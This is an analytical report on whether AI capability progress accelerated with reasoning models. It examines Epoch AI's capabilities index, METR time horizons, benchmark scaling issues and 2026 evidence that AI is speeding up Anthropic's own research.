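On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AlexNet became known by winning a contest, but the evidence that reasoning models began a new trend comes from measures that researchers built from many different tests. Part of the dispute is about those measures.

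One of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single test, or benchmark, is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link many benchmarks together with one formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In the published index, which uses larger numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

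METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original figures, which it has since revised, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

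### The first estimates

Epoch AI looked for a break among the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and the end of 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and kept the date with the smallest squared error. The best fit was 8 April 2024, with scores growing 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. METR's time horizon showed a similar change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. METR's researchers had earlier noticed that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four, which Ho and colleagues convert to an acceleration of 75%.

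The ECI result was very uncertain. The 90% interval for the increase in speed ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. By one standard criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the data favoured two lines over one by a factor of 5.7. That factor would raise the chance of a new regime from the invented starting value of 2% to about 10%.

The scores behind the estimate give another reason to doubt the trend break. The record rose from 104 points in December 2021 to 126 when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. Over the next year it rose by less than one point. The "old rate" of 8.3 points a year averages this very fast period with the near standstill that followed. Over the whole four years the record rose by about 13 points a year, close to the supposedly new rate. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large advance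 followed by a lull, which would make a return to the ordinary rate look like an acceleration.

Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain (the interval for the first record-holder, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110) and reports that leaving them out does not change its conclusions much. But leaving them out removes the years of fast progress, so the earlier trend is then based only on the lull.

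METR's figures go back further and allow a rough check. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled about every 4.3 months. This suggests that the growth rate rose, but by about a third rather than doubling. The check is rough because GPT-2 could do so little that METR can hardly measure its horizon.

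### Four measures and eight curves

The first ECI analysis compared only two shapes, a single straight line and a pair of straight lines that meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes on four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of problems, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write working machine-learning code.

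| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single line | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest, free to differ in both height and slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a date that the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | Acceleration that weakens over time |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
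| Exponential | A rate that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Infinite capability at a finite date, like the curve for warships |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast:

1. Take only the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Fit each curve to those data.
3. Compare its predictions with the models that came out in the following six months, and record the typical error.
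4. Add the next data point, fit every curve again, and repeat to the end of the series.
5. Average the errors. The curve with the lowest average forecast best.

Epoch AI chose six months in advance as the main horizon, and also calculated errors for the next data point and for three, nine and twelve months. To test whether the ranking was stable, it dropped data points one at a time. Any curve that did better than the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best.

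On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line performed best, with no sign of acceleration.

However, for each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant rate since 2023, but weaker evidence that the acceleration was a jump followed by a steeper line.

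### Separating the jump from the new rate

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives enough detail about the two ECI lines to fill in the jump-and-slope equation. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year (b). On the day of o1-mini's release, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points higher (c), and it rises by 14.2 points a year, which is 7.8 points a year faster (d).

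The jump equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, which was far too small to qualify for AI Impacts' list of discontinuities. After seven months, the faster rate had added more progress than the jump had.

| Date | Old line | Old line plus the jump | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 133 | 137 | 137 (o1-mini) |
| August 2025 | 138 | 143 | 150 (GPT-5) |
| June 2026 | 144 | 148 | 162 (Claude Fable 5) |

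Fitting a single curve to all the data is a poor way to separate a one-time jump from a lasting change in the growth rate. A smooth curve cannot jump, so any jump in the data appears as acceleration. The same happens with two lines that have to meet. Flexible curves can also overfit.

Forecast errors show when a jump has been mistaken for acceleration, or the reverse. If reasoning models had brought only a jump, a forecast based on acceleration would have been too high, and the error would have grown every month. But the rate of improvement rose too, so a forecast based on the jump alone would have been about four points too low after six months. That error would be noticeable because new records usually fall within about one point of the trend line for reasoning models.

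Another advantage of the split is that it sorts models by type as well as by date. Developers kept releasing non-reasoning models for some months after o1-mini, and these serve as a control group, as the entries without deep networks did in the 2012 image contest. One of them, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 138, compared with 143 for OpenAI's o1 two months earlier. The control group ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

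The test was less strict than it sounds. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had done well, which is presumably why the split was among the eight curves. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have thought of it. Fitting a line also takes two points, and the second reasoning model to set an ECI record came out in December 2024, so the forecasts that test the second line cover only about 16 months.

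### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly an acceleration could be detected. In a typical run, they simulated 600 models released over ten years, created 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, and gave each model scores on a quarter of them. They doubled the models' rate of improvement at the start of 2027. A program then used only the scores to estimate each model's capabilities, fitted two lines to the estimates for the record-setting models, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

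When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the program detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which rose about fourfold when noise went from half the normal level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

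In simulations without any acceleration, the program also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, even if the program never missed a real acceleration, an alarm could multiply the odds of a new trend by at most 2.6, which would raise the 2% starting chance to about 5%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure of two to three months but omits the false-alarm rate, which makes the method look much better than it is. It does add that a real acceleration might be gradual, while the simulated one was sudden.

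When Ho and colleagues ran the same program on real data, it found a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold increase in speed. This was just below their threshold of a factor of two, so the program did not flag it.

Epoch AI's ECI scores suggest that it took most of a year to confirm that progress had sped up. In December 2024 o1 scored 143. Based on the trend for non-reasoning models, nine out of ten new records would fall between 129 and 139. The score showed that the old trend no longer described the best models, but a one-time jump could have caused this without a change in the rate of improvement. By April 2025 four reasoning models had set records. A line through their scores rises by about 16 points a year, with a standard error of 3, but four models are too few to be confident that the rate differs from the old trend's 6 points a year. By August six had set records, and the estimate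 was 14 points a year with a standard error of 1.5, which is clearly faster than the old trend.

That calculation probably understates the detection lag somewhat, because it uses scores that Epoch AI estimated in 2026, with more benchmarks than anyone had at the time. Still, a lag of about a year is much shorter than the one for US productivity, mainly because the rate more than doubled and the measure has little noise.

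### A break before the first reasoning model

Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues both placed the ECI break in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview and o1-mini. Even the 90% interval for the date ends in August, before either model was released. This seems to be a serious problem for the idea that reasoning models caused the break.

Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI's first analysis forced the two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September and then continued at a faster rate, the steeper line has to be extended backwards to meet the old one, so they meet before September. With the slopes and jump given above, they meet in early February 2024. A fitted break in April is therefore about what one would expect from a change in September.

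But progress among non-reasoning models had also sped up. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points in the following year. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to these models doesn't show this change. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the earlier gain may have been larger, but something other than long written reasoning probably contributed to the speedup.

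Epoch AI accepts that its division is not clean. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning in training and more computation when a model answers. Some of these changes could have improved models that do not write out their reasoning. "Reasoning models" is therefore a convenient name for a group of changes, and there is better evidence that the group mattered as a whole than that any one change did.

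### Scales without a natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress depend on arbitrary choices of scale, because nobody has a unit for AI comparable to the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of heating at any temperature. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 25 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in minutes of time horizon, slightly smaller in doublings of the horizon, and perhaps twice as large on an early version of the ECI.

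The size of a unit in the ECI depends on its formula, which uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark and so treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, and it fitted the data equally well, so the S-shape is not the only option. Lewis expects most reasonable shapes to give the same broad picture, and his main worry is that the benchmarks changed along with the models.

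Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly for mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do well. Lewis finds that they separate weaker from stronger models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The formula corrects for this difference, but it assumes that all the benchmarks measure the same general ability. If the newer ones emphasise reasoning, the index will too, and reasoning models will appear to pull ahead faster.

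METR's measure may contain a similar bend. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that require many actions. If a job takes five actions and a model's success rate on each rises from 80% to 90%, its success rate on the whole job rises from 33% to 59%. Steady improvement on single actions would then look like an acceleration once models moved on to the longer jobs. Lewis observes that scores on METR's tasks began to rise faster at about the time of that move, in 2024. If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because both changed from easier tests to reasoning tests at about the same time. WeirdML, a single benchmark that does not join older tests to newer ones, shows no acceleration.

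Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if benchmarks had become sharper and the formula had properly corrected for that. He did not recalculate the ECI from only older or only newer benchmarks, because with so little data even a real break would probably disappear.

The objection casts more doubt on the two- to threefold increase in the rate of improvement than on the jump. The increase compares distances on different parts of the scale, and a stretched scale makes every model seem to improve faster above a certain level. This fits the otherwise puzzling acceleration of non-reasoning models. But stretching a scale never changes the order of the models on it, so it cannot explain why o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite being two months older. The jump is therefore fairly secure, unless the choice of benchmarks favoured reasoning models from the start.

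### Mathematics, programming and everything else

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have tried to improve their models in both. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

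Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. This correlation is weak evidence that models improved at anything besides programming, because two indices that both depend heavily on programming would agree closely either way.

WeirdML also consists of programming, so it does not supply the missing evidence. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark shows no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Lewis's explanation is a third possibility, and the data are insufficient to choose between the three.

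Forecasters therefore have no measured trend break to extrapolate for AI's performance in law, management or scientific judgement. The acceleration may well extend to those fields, but showing this would require long series of scores on hard-to-check tasks. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks covering many generations of models limits its analysis.

### More frequent releases

Suppose a company has an excellent model ready and can either release it in January or publish a series of intermediate versions first. Lewis points out that on a chart that ranks models, publishing the intermediate versions looks like an unprecedented burst of progress, although the final model is the same. Charts of record scores are less vulnerable because the total gain does not depend on the number of steps. But if the fit weights each new record equally, months with many releases influence the result more.

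Epoch AI dealt with this by preparing the data in four ways. One of them draws a straight line between successive records and takes a value from that line for every day, so that a month with five releases counts no more than a month with one. The main conclusions stayed the same.

The frequency and size of the records offer another check. Splitting a given amount of progress into more releases would make records more frequent and smaller. Epoch AI's later scores show records that were both more frequent and larger:

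| | March 2023 to June 2024 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New records per year | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Average gain per record | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Progress per year | 3 points | 15 points |

The first column covers the slow period after GPT-4, so the contrast overstates the long-run change. But the contrast still shows that more frequent releases alone cannot explain the acceleration.

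### The faster rate since 2024

Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores lie close to a straight line that rises 14 points a year. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These scores show neither a return to the old rate nor a second acceleration.

No model set a record between 9 June and 1 September 2026, when Epoch AI's data end. This 84-day gap is shorter than the 104-day gap after o1, and the strongest models released in July were below the trend line but within its 90% range. An observer on 1 September therefore had no good reason to think the fast period was over.

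The faster rate had also lasted only 21 months in the record scores, far less than the fast periods in superconductors and US productivity, both of which ended. As in those two cases, the steadiness of AI's faster rate so far gives little indication of when it will end.

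## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, 2026: judging a jump while it is new

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it did not offer to the general public. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old. Readers began arguing that same day about whether AI progress had sped up, though they had only one new data point. Later models have since provided more evidence, some of it from inside Anthropic.

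### The first readings

Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Some readers converted this score into METR's time horizon and saw an obvious break from the trend. They got about 68 hours, 5.7 times the value for Opus 4.6. An increase that large in 61 days would mean a doubling every 24 days, compared with about four months in METR's recent data.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published the same day, forecast a much lower time horizon for Mythos Preview, about 16 hours. It based the forecast on a comparison of 19 models' time horizons with their combined scores on other tests. Among the 14 most recent kinds of model, from the reasoning era, the scores accounted for 98% of the variation in horizons. In May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

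Donahue's forecast did well, but it is weaker evidence for an unchanged trend than it seems. He started from Mythos Preview's own scores, so his success shows that its horizon matched its other abilities. The forecast would also have done well if a break in the trend had raised all of them together.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, also thought Mythos Preview was on trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had fitted two trends to results from its own tests of hacking ability. In May it reported that Mythos Preview exceeded both, but that it was "too early to tell" whether a new trend had begun.

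In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looked at revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration could reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

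In an invented example, one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Neither company's growth rate changes, but the faster one makes up more of the total each year. Todd left open whether Anthropic could stay near tenfold growth once it made up most of the total. If it could, the industry as a whole really would be growing faster than before.

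### Sixteen hours against the old trend

METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of four months, two months of ordinary progress gives

12 × 2^(2/4) = 17 hours

so "at least 16" is what the trend predicted. But other trends predict nearly the same thing. A doubling time of seven months gives 15 hours and one of three months gives 19. The interval is far wider than these differences. At its lower end, Mythos Preview would be worse than Opus 4.6, and at its upper end the horizon would have doubled every four weeks. METR's measurement was consistent with the old trend, then, but also with no progress at all and with an explosion. The estimate of 68 hours is the only one mentioned so far that falls outside the interval.

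The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. If the four-month trend starts from GPT-5.2's six hours instead, it reaches just 12 hours by April, and 16 hours is a discontinuity of a little under two months. The jump looks smaller when measured from Opus 4.6 because that model was already above this trend. Taking each new record as the baseline for the next makes a run of large advances look less remarkable than it is.

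### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's interval is wide because of how METR calculates the horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when there are plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

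If a model can do three of those five tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that length runs from 15% to 95%. Repeating the same five tasks hardly helps, because any of them may happen to suit AI models unusually well or badly. METR had anticipated the problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this delayed the problem by only a few months.

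One partial remedy is the 80% horizon, which METR reads off the same curve at a success rate of 80%. It is much shorter, so more of the tasks lie near it. Another is to use measures that don't require timing people. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* mentions AI judges that estimate how hard a task is, and data from ordinary use. But many such measures would not be in human hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. This would make a trend break harder to identify, because the old series ends about where the possible break begins, and the new one has no earlier data for comparison.

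METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may force it to skip some models. In November 2026, the longest time horizon listed by Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, was still roughly 17 hours, for a model from April. Time horizons had been the most prominent measure in arguments about the pace of AI, but they therefore provide no firm evidence about the seven months since.

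Percentage scores also mislead, because they make steady progress look like a surge in the middle of the scale and a plateau at the top. Under the formula behind the ECI, a model that gains one unit of capability at a time scores 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on the same test.

Converting percentages to odds straightens the curve, but near 100% it also magnifies the effect of small flaws in the benchmark. A score of 93.9% is odds of about 15 to 1. If 6% of the problems were faulty and impossible to solve as marked, the highest possible score would be 94%, and the same result would mean odds of over 900 to 1 on the sound problems. Nobody knew the real ceiling of SWE-bench Verified in April, which is the main reason to distrust the estimate of 68 hours.

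The set-up of a test can affect scores more than the difference between two generations of models. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare developers' models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available as it works. A chart that used the first set-up for one model and the second for its successor would therefore show a large jump even if the two models were identical.

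ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is the right choice for measuring trends, though 99.9% may better describe what a customer gets. If developers keep improving the software around their models, tests with a fixed set-up will miss some of the resulting progress, while letting the set-up change will make it hard to separate that progress from improvements in the models.

### Mythos and the capabilities index

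The ECI is less affected when any single test becomes too easy, since harder benchmarks replace the easy ones. Mythos Preview is not among the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026, so we have to judge its generation by Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic announced in June together with Mythos 5. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5, compared with the 162 that the trend line for reasoning models had reached.

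On the broadest public measure, the frontier was on the trend line two months after Mythos Preview. This makes a general break from the trend in April unlikely. It is still consistent with the UK institute's result, because hacking ability could easily have jumped while general ability did not.

### When AI does part of the research

By 2026 there was good reason to suspect a new trend, regardless of the scores, because AI models were doing part of the work of building their successors. Better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models. The extreme form of this feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement.

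Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

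No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. But if the threshold is 2, a result of 1.97 counts as "not yet" reaching it, which gives a quite different impression from "roughly 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

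In September Anthropic published a different kind of measure. The company had divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and used Claude to rate how much of each Claude did. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March, 3% in April, 12% in May and 26% by August, with people approving the results. No part was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task exactly agreed only 35% of the time.

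A share of the work is not a speed, though. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If p is 26% and AI does that part instantly, the factor is only 1.35. Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, so the true factor was probably higher, but we can't tell from the ratings how much higher.

Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from informal polls in which staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. By the same formula, if the estimate were true of 55% of the work and the rest went no faster, the company as a whole would move twice as fast. METR nevertheless treated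 the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, including its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate productivity from what staff produced instead of what they said. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that researchers more than doubled their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The one about the value of a line looks the most doubtful, because AI models make code easier to produce, and people tend to produce more of something when it takes less effort, even where it is worth little.

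In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued against an acceleration, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with rising benchmark scores, because models can improve quickly on tests with clear answers while contributing little more to open-ended research. It is harder to reconcile with AI speeding up research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published much better evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and three colleagues. From August to October, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

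METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval excludes an unchanged rate, but it covers only the uncertainty within one version of the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic was behind the best models in 2025 and some of its later progress was catching up. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their earlier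 models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 is too low.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on catching up. The rates below are calculated from the scores at the start and end of each period.

| Models compared | Points a year, February 2024 to September 2025 | Points a year from September 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 12.9 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
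| Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Best model of any developer, up to June 2026 | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5, and in June 2026 its best model held the record. Catching up therefore explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration in the public scores. The acceleration of the frontier itself is too small to rely on, because moving the split back seven weeks to the release of GPT-5 lowers the ratio in the last row from 1.2 to 0.9.

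The first two rows differ by a single model, released 12 days after Opus 4.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes this pattern as the best case for scepticism. Someone who looks only at public models can see one step up with the Mythos generation and an otherwise unchanged rate. In this report's terms, that would be a large draw or a level jump rather than a trend break.

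METR had evidence against this reading that outsiders could not have had. Anthropic had finished training three more models between July and October, and their scores continued the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. If the jump had been a single step, the estimate would have fallen as time passed. The estimate does, however, depend on dating all the models the same way. If older models were dated by their release and newer ones by the end of training, three months earlier, an unchanged rate would look like an acceleration of 1.25 over a year.

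METR also warned that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 2024 break is open to the same doubt because it followed the lull after GPT-4. METR added that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

### What caused the acceleration

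METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of that came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). With the lower ratio of 1.4, the figure would be 1.3, the top of the range that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

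Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could be read in several ways. Its own staff did not all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that details of what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

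The redactions should lower confidence in the cause of the acceleration more than in the acceleration itself. Other people can compare published scores with METR's figures, and models released later will show whether the internal scores were real. There is no similar way to check how much AI contributed. However, METR had no obvious reason to favour a high number, and it had openly criticised Anthropic's evidence six months earlier.

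### A higher speed or a rising one

One more result has appeared on the ECI since METR's assessment. Globaia's November chart shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. By then the line for reasoning models had reached about 168, so the new record was six points above it, or five months of progress. Earlier records mostly fell within a point of the line. However, Epoch AI recalculates all scores as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4 has 122 points in this edition instead of 126, and scores at the top of the scale may also have moved by a few points.

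Even so, the record now fits an acceleration better than the results up to June did, and it involves the whole frontier, not just Anthropic. The situation resembles December 2024, when o1 was clearly off the old trend but a one-time jump could have explained it. The "on trend" verdicts of April and May were reasonable for Mythos Preview's horizon, but they look worse as forecasts of the rest of the year. The UK institute's refusal to decide has held up better than either side's answer.

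Several writers now accept that Anthropic sped up but disagree about what comes next. A November article in the publication Scheme points out that METR's data fit a one-time jump as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. The article puts the true acceleration at 1.2 to 1.5 if one larger training run caused much of the jump. Compute did not grow faster overall, but a company can put more of its compute into a single run.

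The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the loop more seriously. In August, even its most bullish author had put the chance of a pace as fast as METR's below 4%. According to Globaia, the group's model now forecasts that 2027 will bring as much progress as four to five years at the old rate if there is a loop, and as much as two years if the present pace holds. All six authors expect an AI to match the best human researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

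The illustration below shows how soon scores could be used to tell the two apart. The old rate is 15 points a year, and the present rate is double that. In the loop, the speed is 2 × 1.53^P times the old rate, where P is the progress so far, measured in years at the old rate. The 1.53 is chosen to give about four and a half years of progress in the first year.

| After | Gain if the present pace holds | Gain with a loop |
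|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 6 months | 15 points | 20 points |
| 12 months | 30 points | 67 points |

Epoch AI's scores for the best models are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so three months would be too short to show a change in trend. Several models in a row might show one after six months. Like the hyperbola for warships, this loop reaches infinity after a finite time, here 14 months, so something would have to slow it down before then. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new ideas would slow it within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident.

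The comparison also works only if developers keep improving their models at full effort. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. If companies do so, a fall in scores back towards the lower line will no longer show whether there was a loop.
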